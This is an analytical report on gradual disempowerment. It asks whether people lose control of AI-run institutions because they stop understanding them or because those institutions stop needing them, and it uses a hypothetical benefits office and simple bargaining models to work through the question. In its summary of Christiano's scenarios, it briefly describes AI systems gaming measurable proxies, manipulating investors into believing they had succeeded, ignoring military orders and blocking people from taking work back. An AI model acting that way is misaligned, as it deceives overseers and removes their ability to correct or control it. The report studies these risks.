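# Loss of Understanding or Loss of Bargaining Power: Which One Disempowers People in a World Run by AI?

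## Two ways to lose control, and what it means to ask which one matters

As firms, public agencies and armies hand more of their decisions and work to artificial intelligence, people could lose control of those institutions in two ways. They could stop understanding the institutions, or they could still understand them but lose bargaining power because the institutions no longer need anything from them. Researchers who worry about this tend to expect both losses but seldom say which would do the damage. The answer affects what to do next, because a clear explanation is little help to people whom nobody has to listen to, and people with a strong bargaining position may waste it if they can't tell what to ask for. In this report, "AI-run system" means any institution or process, such as a firm, agency, market or army, in which AI makes most of the decisions and does most of the work.

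### A benefits office in two versions

In a hypothetical city, an AI system runs the benefits office. It receives applications for housing and income support, checks them against tax records, sets the payment and answers appeals.

Parts of this already exist. Trelleborg, a Swedish city of 40,000, was the country's first municipality to fully automate such decisions, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation* (2020). New applicants met a caseworker, then reapplied every month. If they reapplied online, simple rule-following software compared their income and expenses with the previous month's, pulled records from a database covering seven agencies, and decided in less than a minute. It passed unusual cases to a human, and in practice it handled about one reapplication in three. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Going to Work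 at City Hall* described AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, taking on permits and benefits claims. The imaginary city goes further than either, with no caseworkers left.

In version A, residents cannot understand the office's decisions. When a payment arrives or shrinks, none of them can check why. But the city still depends on their work and taxes. They drive its buses, staff its hospitals and fund most of its budget.

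In version B, the office explains in plain language which rule and data it used for every decision, and what would have changed the result. But the city now gets its revenue from taxes on AI-run firms, and machines do its work. If every resident stopped working and paying taxes tomorrow, the city would still have the money and labor it needs.

Suppose the office cuts housing support by a tenth in both versions. The residents of version A know only that they are getting less money. They can stop the buses, but they can't say which rule they want restored, and they might settle for a concession that leaves the rule change in place. Each resident of version B gets a letter that explains exactly what happened and why, but can do no more than write back.

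In version A, however, the people who draw benefits are often not the people whose work the city needs most. A claimant without a job has little to withhold on her own. Any bargaining power belongs to the residents as a group, and it helps her only if the bus drivers choose to use it on her behalf.

### Comprehension, leverage, entitlement and control

Comprehension is the ability of affected people to tell what a system does, what it does to them, and what would change it.

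Leverage is the ability to hurt others by withholding or disrupting something they need. When Kungsbacka, another Swedish town, brought in Trelleborg's model in 2018, 12 of its 16 social workers left their jobs in protest. This was a clear use of leverage, but it is hard to say what it achieved. Kungsbacka had still not fully automated its decisions by early 2020, but a representative of the workers' union had also argued that automated decisions might be illegal, and that legal doubt may explain the delay equally well.

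Entitlement is a right, vote or property claim that others honour without anyone forcing them to at that moment. For example, the Swedish journalist Freddi Ramel asked the city of Trelleborg for the source code of its benefits software. The city refused, at one point calling the code a trade secret. Ramel had no means of hurting the city, but he could rely on a freedom-of-information law. An administrative court of appeal ruled that the code was an official document, and he received it.

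Control here means the ability to change what a system does. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) object that writers on the subject rarely define control. They say people have it when they can choose goals within their reach and count on meeting them, provided the outcome was not "a foregone conclusion" anyway. That condition rules out cases like the sunrise, which people want and get but do not control. Similarly, a resident who wants her payment on Friday and receives it every Friday does not control the office if it would have paid her anyway. Their definition is wider than the one used here because it covers people's goals in general. A claimant who can live on savings, for example, may reach her goals without changing anything the office does.

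Control is therefore separate from welfare, which is how well a system treats someone. Version B could pay twice as much as version A. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same distinction when it defines permanent disempowerment as humanity losing meaningful influence over where civilisation is going, along with any realistic way to restore it. Under this definition, people can be disempowered while they survive and prosper. The paper adds that handing decisions to AI is not disempowerment as long as people can still revise the arrangement or replace the system. So how generous a benefits office is does not show whether residents have control over it.

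### Three things a resident might understand

"Understanding the system" can mean knowing how it works, what it does to me, or what I could do about it. I can know one of these without knowing the others.

Ramel asked how the system works. Trelleborg released 136,000 lines of rules in 127 files, some of them apparently out of use. The program was simple by the standards of 2026, but without the data it draws on, nobody could be certain what the rules did. Simon Vinge, chief economist of the social workers' union, had been asking for over a year how the software reached its decisions. He still did not know which factors led to a refusal, and wrote that having the code changed nothing.

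Portugal's social security website, by contrast, has calculators that let people work out in advance what they are due. United Nations University points out that these calculators use the same legal formula as the administration, so a claimant can know what the system will decide without seeing its code.

Knowing what to do about it is a separate kind of knowledge, some of which AI now supplies. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) lists ways AI agents can help people deal with government, such as explaining complex rules in plain words, checking a person's data against the conditions for a benefit, and looking for benefits the person had never heard of. Language models can also draft a legally coherent complaint. With such help, a claimant may file the right appeal without knowing how the office works.

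Control depends most directly on this practical knowledge, while a full account of the software matters more to someone who wants to redesign the office.

The same research shows how hard it is to separate comprehension from leverage. Schmitz and his colleagues collected 84 possible cases, in 11 jurisdictions, of AI-assisted requests flooding public services. Some German social courts blame AI-generated claims for most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. Thousands of people who know what to file can overwhelm an office, which comes close to leverage even if none of them intends it. This effect may not last, because Schmitz and his colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most such surges. The quickest way is to charge a fee, which keeps out the poorest people first.

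### Gradual disempowerment, and a comparison with cattle

The wider worry behind the benefits office has a name. Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step loss of human influence over economy, state and culture as AI replaces human participation, without any sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, developed the idea as an alternative to the familiar story of a rogue AI that seizes power. In their version each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked, while firms and ministries turn to machines because machines do the job better or more cheaply, and institutions that served people largely because they depended on them lose the reason to do so. The result need not look like a disaster. People might stay rich and go on voting while steering very little. (*Situational* disempowerment, a term from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), is a smaller thing.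 It concerns what happens to individual people as they use a language model, and the paper itself treats the societal kind as more permanent and more structural.)

Kulveit and his co-authors describe both losses but do not separate them. This is clearest at the extreme of their economic scenario, where markets have become too fast and complex for people to follow or regulate. They write that people might then live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they "neither comprehend nor influence". They do not indicate whether the lack of understanding causes the lack of influence. A cow that understood the farm would probably be no better off, because she would still be behind the fence.

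The comparison also fits poorly with the paper's own emphasis on dependence. A farm needs its cattle because it would have nothing to sell without them, yet the cattle have little influence. They can't withhold what the farmer wants, and perhaps they also don't understand enough to try. Being needed gives a group leverage only if it can also refuse.

Their discussion of governments joins the two losses in the same way. Citizens find it harder to understand or criticise decisions as AI makes government more complex, and protest weakens as the state relies less on their cooperation. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes the whole process as a single chain. People keep their votes and formal authority, but delegation to AI reduces human "capacity", which makes it impossible to contest anything. Capacity there could mean knowing how to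 object, or having enough power to make an objection count. The difference hardly matters for a warning, since people may lose both, but it matters a great deal to a city council that has money either to explain its decisions or to keep people in work that the city relies on.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no meaningful opposition, as though people would not reflect on what was happening to them. The objection bears on both losses, because opposition requires people who understand what is going on, or think they do, and who have some means of making trouble. A scenario in which nobody resists assumes that at least one of these conditions is missing, and it should specify which. Jedlička also stresses that people act on their interpretation of events and not on the facts, so a rumour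 can break a sound bank. Similarly, the bus drivers of version A might strike over a mistaken theory of the benefit cut and still win.

### Four meanings of "operative"

A factor is the operative variable if changing it, with the other held fixed, changes how much control people have. People who accept this definition can still misunderstand each other, because "comprehension is what matters" can mean four things. It may mean that comprehension is necessary for control, so that people without it have none, or that it is sufficient, so that people who have it need nothing else. It may also mean that a little more comprehension adds more control than a little more leverage would, or only that comprehension is the first to fail as AI takes over.

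A toy formula shows how far the answers can diverge. Score comprehension *C* and leverage *L* from 0 to 1, and suppose that the residents' control over the benefits office is

*K* = *L* × (0.2 + 0.8 × *C*).

The numbers are invented, and the formula is built on the assumptions that leverage is indispensable and that people who use it without any comprehension get a fifth of what well-informed people would get. Swapping *L* and *C* in the formula would represent the opposite view. Version A has high leverage and little comprehension (*L* = 0.9, *C* = 0.1), which gives control of about 0.25. Version B has the reverse (*L* = 0.1, *C* = 0.9), which gives about 0.09.

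Under this formula, people need leverage to have any control, since control is zero when *L* = 0. They don't need comprehension, because full leverage with *C* = 0 still gives them control of 0.2. Whether that is sufficient depends on the standard. It might be enough to stop the worst cuts, but it would not be enough to design a decent benefit.

Which factor matters more at the margin depends on the version of the city. In version A, raising comprehension by 0.1 adds about 0.07 to control, while raising leverage by 0.1 adds about 0.03. In version B, the same increase in comprehension adds less than 0.01, while the same increase in leverage adds 0.09. A reformer in version A should therefore work on comprehension, even though leverage is the factor nobody can do without.

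The formula does not determine which factor fails first. Residents might stop understanding the office's reasoning in the year it installs the AI, while the city goes on needing their work for another twenty years. Comprehension would then fail first, but that alone would not make it important, since people stop understanding many things without losing control.

The formula omits entitlement, and including it can overturn the result. If officials still honour council elections, the residents of version B can vote to reverse the cut without any leverage. A fair comparison of the two losses therefore has to hold rights fixed. The engineering model that Chin and colleagues use has the same gap. In that model, control requires a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and a failure at any of the three breaks it. Comprehension roughly corresponds to sensing and leverage to intervention,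 so both seem necessary. But people can intervene through a court or a ballot as well as through a strike.

### Where the accounts disagree

Real groups have stood in all four combinations of the two factors.

| | Others need what they supply | Others do not need what they supply |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand the system** | Organised dockers | Displaced weavers |
| **They do not understand it** | Enslaved or conscripted labourers kept uninformed | Young children |

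The dockers and the young children don't help us choose between comprehension and leverage, because on either view the dockers should have control and the children should have none. The two views differ only on the mixed cells, where version B of the imaginary city belongs with the weavers and version A with the labourers. If comprehension is what matters, the weavers should have kept a good deal of control and the labourers should have had little. If leverage is what matters, the reverse should be true. If people need both, neither group should have had much control. If rights are enough on their own, each group's control should match what law or custom granted it, regardless of what the group understood or who needed it.

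Even the mixed cells need careful reading. Masters and armies used force to stop labourers from refusing work, so those labourers, like the cattle, were needed but could not refuse. Their lack of control is not clear evidence that leverage doesn't matter, because they may never have had any. Displaced workers lose income as well as bargaining power, and poverty can weaken people in other ways. A historical case is informative to the extent that one factor changed while force and rights stayed roughly the same.

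## The case that people lose control because they no longer understand

People who take this view would worry most about version A of the benefits office, where residents could put real pressure on the city but can't tell what the city is doing to them. They expect owners, voters and ministers to keep their powers but achieve less and less with them, because people who can no longer tell whether using a power worked can't use it well.

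### Success that nobody can check

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to try to do what people want), set out this worry in *What failure looks like* (2019). In his example, a campaigner who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. But if she wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants, she has to understand what she is doing. She can't rely on trial and error alone, because no quick measurement shows whether her help was any good.

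Christiano finds the same gap between fewer reported crimes and fewer crimes, and between wealth on paper and effective control over resources. He expects the gap to widen with machine learning, which improves by searching through huge numbers of possible strategies. Institutions that adopt it would get much better at whatever they can measure and drift away from what people wanted the measurements to represent. A police force would reduce complaints, eventually by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors would own shares in ever more profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulated them into believing they had succeeded.

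For a while people notice problems and fix them by choosing better measures or banning the worst tricks. Christiano's central claim is that these repairs eventually become too hard for human reasoning. People then hand them to automated systems, which again pursue something measurable. He doubts that everyone would ever agree that things have gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer for a time. Many would sense a problem and demand reform, but they would aim at the wrong things.

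In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Christiano compared humanity's position to that of a very rich person who gives instructions to subordinates and finds that nothing happens. She can't find out what is going on or whom to hold responsible. The example is useful because she still has money, which other people want. Suppose someone told her which subordinate had ignored her. If she could then replace him and get the work done, she had lost control because of her ignorance, but if his replacement ignored her too, there was another cause.

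Christiano's scenarios include both loss of understanding and loss of bargaining power. He also imagines military leaders who give an order to automated forces and find that the forces ignore it. Better information would not help those leaders much. When Filan asked why people couldn't take work back from AI, Christiano answered that they might have no other way of doing it as efficiently, that they might be unsure whether things were going well, and that the AI systems could stop them. Only the second of these reasons is a failure of understanding, so Christiano supports the comprehension view less than his examples of investors and police chiefs suggest. His essay is also a forecast without data, and it depends on a guess that measurements will go wrong faster than people can fix them.

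### Rules that nobody can read

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) treats the problem as one of political legitimacy, meaning whether a government has the right to coerce people. "Algocracy" is his word for government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit how people can take part. He does not mean that machines seize power. He also distinguishes two complaints that people often confuse. Hiddenness is when data about people is collected and used without their knowledge, and opacity is when human reason can't follow how the system reaches its results. Privacy law deals with hiddenness, but a system could still be opaque even if people knew what data it used.

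He argues that decision procedures are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves less room for either, so he concludes that it threatens legitimacy.

The argument depends on how much understanding the first premise requires. Danaher thinks citizens need to know more than the purpose of a program that picks out likely tax evaders, because respecting them as equals requires letting them examine and dispute the factors it uses, though not every detail. To show how little people understand when they know only a system's purpose, he describes Amazon warehouses where an algorithm puts each item wherever there is shelf space. Workers know that this saves space, but because unrelated products sit side by side, they can't find anything unless the algorithm plots a route for them.

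Danaher lists three obstacles to governments using only systems that people can follow. Trade secrets and official secrecy protect many systems. Machine learning produces rules that even the programmers may be unable to explain. Each program also works on top of others, so understanding one may not be enough. The Trelleborg case involved the first obstacle and something like the third, since the rules stayed unclear even after the court ended the secrecy.

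He doesn't think human review solves the problem either. European data protection law already restricted fully automated decisions when he wrote, but a reviewer can't second-guess a system she can't interpret. If the law allowed only systems that experts could interpret, ordinary citizens and judges would still have to take the experts' word. Rule by algorithm would then become rule by the knowledgeable, which political philosophers call epistocracy.

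Danaher's conclusion is about legitimacy rather than control, and a government can lose legitimacy without its citizens losing control, or the reverse. His premise also requires that people can participate in decisions as well as understand them, so an office that was easy to understand but ignored everyone would not satisfy it. He accepts that algorithms can catch tax evaders whom understaffed agencies miss, and may be less biased than officials. He therefore treats lost comprehension as a drawback to weigh against these gains, and does not want to ban algorithms.

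*Governing the Algorithmic City* (Lazar 2024) gives a different explanation of why rule by algorithm is hard to understand. Governments publish laws partly because they rely on people to know the rules and mostly follow them without supervision. Forcing everyone to comply all the time would be expensive. Publishing laws also gives citizens a chance to criticise them, which Lazar calls an "accidental virtue" of law. Software can control what people do without telling them the rules. When Meta wanted to stop users of its virtual world from groping each other's avatars, it didn't need to announce a rule, because it could make it impossible for one avatar to enter another's personal space. Lazar extends this to an imaginary city, Pre-Emptopolis, whose designers remove every option they disapprove of. Its residents might never learn the rules, and the city would run just as well.

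Lazar's account does not fit the comprehension view neatly. If rulers made law public because they needed voluntary compliance, then people understood the law partly because rulers depended on them. Rulers who stopped depending on people would lose that reason to explain the law, and the loss of understanding, though real, would result from a loss of leverage. Lazar also regrets the loss of a second accidental virtue, that people can break a law in public and invite others to join them, which is closer to leverage than to comprehension.

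His earlier *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that officials have authority partly because people know, or reasonably believe, that those officials have a right to it, and people can't know this without explanations. On this account, officials owe those explanations first to the political community. They need not explain every decision to the person it affects, as long as they can give the public an explanation or the materials to construct one. This standard is easier to meet than Danaher's. A benefits office could meet it if a few journalists, auditors and opposition councillors could work out what it was doing, even if most claimants never could.

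### The minister and the official

Max Weber described an older version of the problem in the early twentieth century. A minister has the right to command a department, but he is an amateur next to its trained officials, who know the files and the procedures. Although he can overrule them, he usually doesn't know when he should.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) turned Weber's observation into an economic model. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the decision. In the model, a boss has to choose among several projects, and her subordinate looks into them and recommends one. If she has learned enough to judge the projects, she picks the one she likes best. If she hasn't, she approves whatever he recommends, because a blind choice could turn out terribly and his favourite is usually worth something to her.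 She keeps the formal authority throughout, but he has the real authority whenever he is informed and she is not.

Before subtracting what it costs her to become informed, the principal can expect

*E*·*B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·*α*·*B*.

*E* is the probability that she is informed, and *B* is what her favourite project is worth to her. With probability 1 − *E* she is uninformed, and the result depends on the agent. He is informed with probability *e*, and then recommends his own favourite, which is worth *α* times *B* to her on average. So *α* measures how well their interests match. At 1, his favourite is as good for her as her own, and near 0 it is almost worthless to her. If neither is informed, nothing happens and she gets nothing.

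In this example, the principal is the imaginary city's council and the agent is its AI-run benefits office. We set *B* = 1 and assume the office always knows what each policy would do, so *e* = 1. The council then gets the following.

| | Council usually informed (*E* = 0.9) | Council seldom informed (*E* = 0.1) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interests mostly match (*α* = 0.8) | 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.16 |
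| Interests mostly diverge (*α* = 0.2) | 0.92 | 0.28 | 0.64 |

The same loss of understanding harms the council four times as much when its interests diverge from the office's. With *e* = 1 and *B* = 1, the harm is always the fall in *E* multiplied by 1 − *α*, so it is proportional to how far the office's aims differ from the council's.

These payoffs measure the council's welfare, not its control. Whatever *α* is, the council makes its own choice nine times in ten at the start and one time in ten at the end, so with *α* = 0.8 it loses most of its control and hardly notices.

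Holding *e* at 1 is a simplification. In the full model, the agent works harder to find projects when the principal interferes less, so the principal benefits somewhat from her own ignorance. The benefit is small here. If *e* rose from 0.5 to 1 as the council lost control, the losses would be 0.12 and 0.63.

Aghion and Tirole make two other assumptions that matter more. The principal knows how well her interests match the agent's, and her gain is a profit that anyone can verify. Christiano's investors have neither advantage, because their advisers make failure look like success. They may believe that *α* is 0.8 when it is 0.2. *α* could even be negative, which the model excludes. A principal who knew that would do better to refuse every proposal.

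The model also gives a reason to expect the worst combination in the table. Aghion and Tirole ask when a subordinate would volunteer information that makes it easier for the boss to investigate. If she becomes informed, she will choose her own favourite, which gives him some share of the benefit he would get from his. If she stays uninformed, he gets his favourite as long as he is informed. He therefore speaks up only if that share is larger than *e*, the probability that he is informed. A subordinate who is informed nine times in ten, and who would get a fifth of his preferred benefit from her choice, does better to keep quiet. The boss is therefore least likely to receive an explanation when their interests diverge, which is when she most needs one. Whether this applies to AI systems depends on whether they have anything like a stake in getting their way, as Aghion and Tirole assume people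 do.

Overload has the same effect as secrecy. A boss with too many matters to decide has little time to learn about each, so she approves projects she would have rejected if she had known more about them. The same applies to offices where AI produces work faster than people can review it, and there are now some measurements of this.

The model is a good test of comprehension because it changes what the principal knows while her right to decide stays the same. But it assumes that the agent obeys whenever she overrules him. Aghion and Tirole show that if the agent holds the right to decide instead, and *e* = 1, the principal gets *α* regardless of *E*. A council that understood everything about its benefits office but couldn't overrule it would get 0.2 in the bottom row. So the model supports the claim that people lose control when they stop understanding, but only for people whose orders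 are still obeyed.

### Patients and air passengers

Most airline passengers could not explain how a plane stays up, and patients under anaesthetic are unaware of what is being done to them, yet both are usually safe. If people can trust others with their lives without understanding what is happening, it seems odd to insist that they must understand how a benefits office works.

Danaher answers that relying on experts is a compromise we should overcome if we could, and that data-mining makes it worse by widening the gap between those who control the data and everyone else. But airline passengers who land safely may not see why their reliance on experts should be overcome.

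A more convincing explanation is that the passenger relies on other people's understanding. Pilots, mechanics and accident investigators know how aircraft work and fail. Regulators can take away a licence, courts can award damages, and a careless pilot risks his own life along with hers. In the model's terms, her own *E* is close to zero, but people with a high *E* act partly on her behalf, and the threat of punishment helps keep their interests close to hers. The patient is in much the same position. These examples show that each member of a society can do without understanding, but not that the society as a whole can.

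The harder case is one in which nobody understands how a system works, though even then people may be able to judge it by its results. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. This worked because relief came quickly, patients could report it, and the pill did not adjust itself to those reports. Results are a less reliable guide to an AI-run benefits office that learns from the number of complaints, because it can lower that number by making complaints harder to file.

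Aghion and Tirole note in a footnote that a principal who can't judge a proposal can also withhold her approval until the agent shows that it would not lose her money. This lets her keep some authority, but only if the agent can give her evidence that she is able to check. Danaher thinks opaque systems may fail to provide such evidence.

When nobody understands how a system works, people still have some protection against quick, obvious harms. Regulators can ground a type of aircraft after two crashes without knowing the cause. People have much less protection against harms that build up slowly or look like success, such as a benefits system that gradually stops reaching people who never learn that they qualified. The comprehension view is strongest for these harms and adds little about the quick, obvious ones.

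### Advisers that understand on people's behalf

A different objection is that people could leave the understanding to AI as well. If every council and claimant had an AI adviser better informed than any human expert, and it pursued their goals, it would hardly matter whether they could follow the details themselves.

This is correct in the model, because when *α* and *e* are both 1, the council gets 1 whatever the value of *E*. Christiano would largely agree. His scenarios describe what happens if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what people want, and he told Filan that the transition to a world run mostly by AI goes well only if some AI systems look out for human interests along the way. So for him, human understanding is not strictly necessary, but it becomes critical when alignment fails.

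Danaher considered private AI assistants in 2016 and was doubtful. Big companies and governments hold most of the data, so they would gain more from such tools than citizens would. Most people could not build their own assistant and would depend on whoever built it. He also drew on chess, where humans and computers then played in teams. Top players often made poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too much. If good teamwork means deferring to the computer, a claimant with an excellent assistant may get good results from the system while taking no real part in running it. She would have lost control, though she might reasonably prefer that to the alternative.

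His point about who builds the assistant is more damaging. An adviser has its own *α*, so a council that can't judge its benefits office and asks an AI adviser to do so must then decide whether to trust the adviser. It could consult several advisers from rival companies, and any disagreement would show that at least one of them was wrong. But it wouldn't know which, and advisers that all learned from the same measure of customer satisfaction might agree on the same wrong answer.

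The objection also depends on *α* staying high after people stop checking. Suppose the office begins with *α* = 0.9. Letting *E* fall from 0.9 to 0.1 then lowers the council's result by only 0.08, and if keeping its own experts costs more than that loss is worth, the council would be sensible to dismiss them. Years later, a new supplier takes over or an update changes the system's goals, and *α* drops to 0.2. A council that had kept its experts would still get 0.92, but this one gets 0.28 and may need years to train people who could explain the drop.

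Aghion and Tirole treat *α* as fixed, but they list ways a boss might raise it, such as careful recruitment, training and rules about what subordinates may do. The council could do all of this with an AI system while it still had people who knew what to look for. Without those people, something else would have to keep the office's interests close to the residents'. The obvious possibility is that whoever runs the office still needs something from the residents.

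## The case that people lose control because they are no longer needed

An institution that nobody checks may still treat people well if it would suffer from treating them badly. In version A of the benefits office, the city has to keep its bus drivers housed and healthy because it needs them at work, whether or not anyone can understand its software. People who hold the leverage view think this kind of dependence produced much of the good treatment we usually credit to votes, laws and public scrutiny. They expect people to lose control when that dependence ends, even if people understand what is happening to them.

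### How dependence keeps institutions in line

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, though nothing guarantees it. People steer these systems explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also steer them implicitly, without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought. Even a dictator depends on officials and police officers, who can be slow to carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues consider this implicit influence more important than the explicit kind, and easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

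AI weakens people's implicit influence over institutions by giving those institutions something else to rely on. A firm that insists on human oversight falls behind rivals that don't. A new expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay minimum wages and social security contributions for people but have few equivalent costs for AI. Once people expect a job to disappear, they stop training for it, which makes AI even more attractive to employers.

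People's explicit influence, such as their influence as consumers, then weakens too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Companies make things for people who have money, and most people have money because they work. Without wages or some replacement for them, people have much less say over what companies make. Strikes and refusals to work for bad employers also become less effective, because those companies can run on AI instead.

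Political power depends less directly on being needed, because people can vote without having a job. Kulveit and his co-authors expect politicians to depend on AI for advice, for drafting laws and even for knowing what the law is. They also argue that a state that gets little from its citizens loses less by taking away their liberties. The second point shows that a government that wanted to ignore elections would have less to fear, but neither point shows that elections would stop counting.

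Two further factors make the process hard to reverse. First, where a market already rewards something harmful, AI will pursue the reward more effectively than people did. Second, people who lose power in one area are more likely to lose it in another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and advertising for more replacement. Even a sensible remedy can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income, people can buy things again, but they then rely for that income on a state that doesn't need them.

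### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) makes a related argument about incentives. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries rich in oil or minerals to leave their people poor. In Drago's first essay on the idea, states, companies and large bureaucracies care about ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten these institutions' hold on power by voting or revolting.

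The first reason explains much of what governments and employers do. A state that taxes workers gets richer by making them more productive, so it builds schools, roads and courts. Silicon Valley companies have fed their engineers and washed their laundry because rivals wanted to hire them. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these investments no longer pay. Drago argues that a state that no longer needs educated workers has no financial reason to fund schools. He accepts the common reply that parents might always want a human teacher, but someone still has to pay for the school.

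He also thinks AI could be a worse curse than oil. Oil may run out or lose its value, which gives its owners a reason to develop their people as a second source of income. AI keeps improving, so its owners would never need a second source.

This is mainly an argument about welfare. A ruler could pay for excellent schools out of kindness or vanity, and the pupils would still have no say. Bargaining power connects the argument to control, because Drago thinks citizens can force changes on a government through their votes and their economic output. One of these two sources of power would remain in a healthy democracy, where he writes that people could vote their way out.

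Kulveit and his co-authors are less hopeful about this. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they think states extended political rights largely because they needed taxpayers, workers and soldiers, which suggests that people may lose even the vote once states no longer need them. Oil states and mass armies are the natural cases for testing this historical claim.

In the discussion under the online introduction to *The Intelligence Curse*, one reader objected that economic pressures of this kind are relatively weak and slow. If people lost control without misaligned AI being the cause, the reader thought, an AI-assisted coup, propaganda or lobbying would be a much more likely explanation than their lack of economic power. The reply was that such pressures can build up unnoticed and then act suddenly in a crisis, as when the world wars quickly forced industrial-age changes on states. Rulers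 who can see where things are heading may also act early. But if leaders can drop people in anticipation, their beliefs about who is needed matter as well as the facts, and those beliefs could be wrong.

### Power as the other side's dependence

*Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) makes the idea behind both arguments precise. It defines A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. This power equals B's dependence on A, which grows with how much B wants what A can provide and shrinks as B finds it easier to get elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of the alternatives. So people have power only over those who depend on them. The residents of version A have power over their own city, which needs them, but none over the city next door.

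In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to do. A third child moves in and makes friends with the first but not the second. The first child now needs the second less and slowly comes to dominate him. Emerson notes that this can happen without any of the children "understanding" it. The second child is left without the first's company more often and gradually feels how much he depends on it. But even if he worked out exactly what had changed, he would still need to find another friend.

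Economists have a way to put numbers on this. In the solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, each side of a bargain gets its fallback, meaning what it would have without a deal, plus half of whatever the deal adds. A worker therefore gets

*a* + (*Y* − *a* − *b*)/2,

where *Y* is what she and the firm produce together, *a* is her fallback and *b* is the firm's. Suppose they produce 100, she could get 20 elsewhere, and the firm could get 40 without her. The deal adds 40, so she gets 20 + 20 = 40 and the firm gets the other 60.

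New technology can change this in two ways. Drago imagines a company that buys laptops for its analysts. The laptops are no use without the analysts, so they raise what the two sides produce together. Years later, the company can buy an AI agent that does an analyst's job better than she does for $10,000 a year. That is at least 80% less than the company pays her, and the agent raises what the company can get without her.

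| | Joint output | Worker's fallback | Firm's fallback | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new technology | 100 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| A laptop for the worker | 120 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| A machine that nearly replaces her | 100 | 20 | 75 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| A machine that fully replaces her | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

When the firm's fallback reaches 80, there is nothing left to bargain over, because the two sides get a total of 100 whether or not they work together. The worker can get no more from the firm than the 20 she could get elsewhere. At the start, the firm would have lost 20 if she had refused to work. It would lose 2.5 when its fallback is 75, and nothing when its fallback is 80.

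AI may make workers more productive for some years and then replace them. Kulveit and his co-authors illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise at first, as machines take over some tasks, and then collapse before the machines can do everything. While wages are rising, workers might reasonably conclude that the warnings about being replaced were wrong.

Employment figures might not show the loss of leverage either. If rival employers buy the same machine, the worker's fallback drops too. Suppose it falls to 5 while the firm's stays at 80. A deal is worth making again, and she gets 12.5. She has a job only because her labor has become cheap, and her refusal would cost the firm just 7.5.

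The formula doesn't include the worker's understanding of the machine, so she gets 22.5 whether she knows exactly how it works or has never seen it. This is the strongest form of the leverage view, but the result depends partly on the assumption in Nash's model that both sides already know the output and each other's fallbacks. A worker who wrongly believes that the firm has a machine worth 75 might settle for 22.5 when she could have had 40. So the formula shows that understanding can't replace a lost bargaining position, but it doesn't show that people can use a good position without understanding it.

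Emerson describes four ways in which the weaker side can restore the balance. It can learn to want less from the stronger side, find what it wants elsewhere, make the stronger side value the relationship more, or join with others to cut off the stronger side's alternatives. Trade unions use the last method. If the firm's original fallback of 40 came from hiring a replacement, and a union persuaded replacements to stay away, that fallback might drop to 10 and the worker's share would rise to 55.

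Because a union cannot persuade a machine to stay away from work, it would have to stop the firm from using the machine, either through the law or by withholding something else the firm still needs, such as maintenance or electricity. People can still learn to want less, but someone who stops asking a benefits office for anything does not gain control over it.

### Taxes, soldiers and police

Besides work, Kulveit and his co-authors discuss two other things that people provide and could in principle withhold. One is taxes. Governments cannot force everyone to pay all the time, so they rely on most people to comply willingly, and they have a reason to keep those people productive. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would depend less on its citizens' compliance and have less reason to keep them productive, much like a state funded mainly by oil.

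Drago suggests watching where governments get their money. In 2022, company taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 6.5% in the United States. If revenue came to look like an oil state's, he would conclude that the curse had taken hold. This measure can mislead, because a government could shift its taxes from wages to profits without needing people any less, provided that the profits still came from human work. The share of profits that companies could earn without people would be a better measure, but it is much harder to estimate.

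Most employees also can't easily withhold tax, because their employer deducts it before paying them. But they can stop working or leave the country, and the government would then lose the tax on their wages. So most people's leverage through taxes comes from their leverage through work and would disappear with it.

Every government so far has needed people, such as soldiers and police, to enforce its orders. It can't treat its forces, or the families and neighbourhoods it recruits from, too badly, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual officers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Autonomous weapons would remove both risks for the government, and AI surveillance could help it stop a protest before it began.

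A small number of soldiers and police officers hold this power, and the rest of the population depends on them to use it well. Residents who live on benefits similarly depend on the bus drivers in version A. But the soldiers matter more, because their choices also affect whether the bus drivers can strike.

### Indispensable and powerless

Max Weber doubted that being needed makes anyone powerful. He asked whether officials must gain power as modern states come to depend on them, and compared this with some socialists' belief that workers would gain power because industry could not run without them. He answered that if being indispensable were enough, slaves should have ruled the societies that depended on their work.

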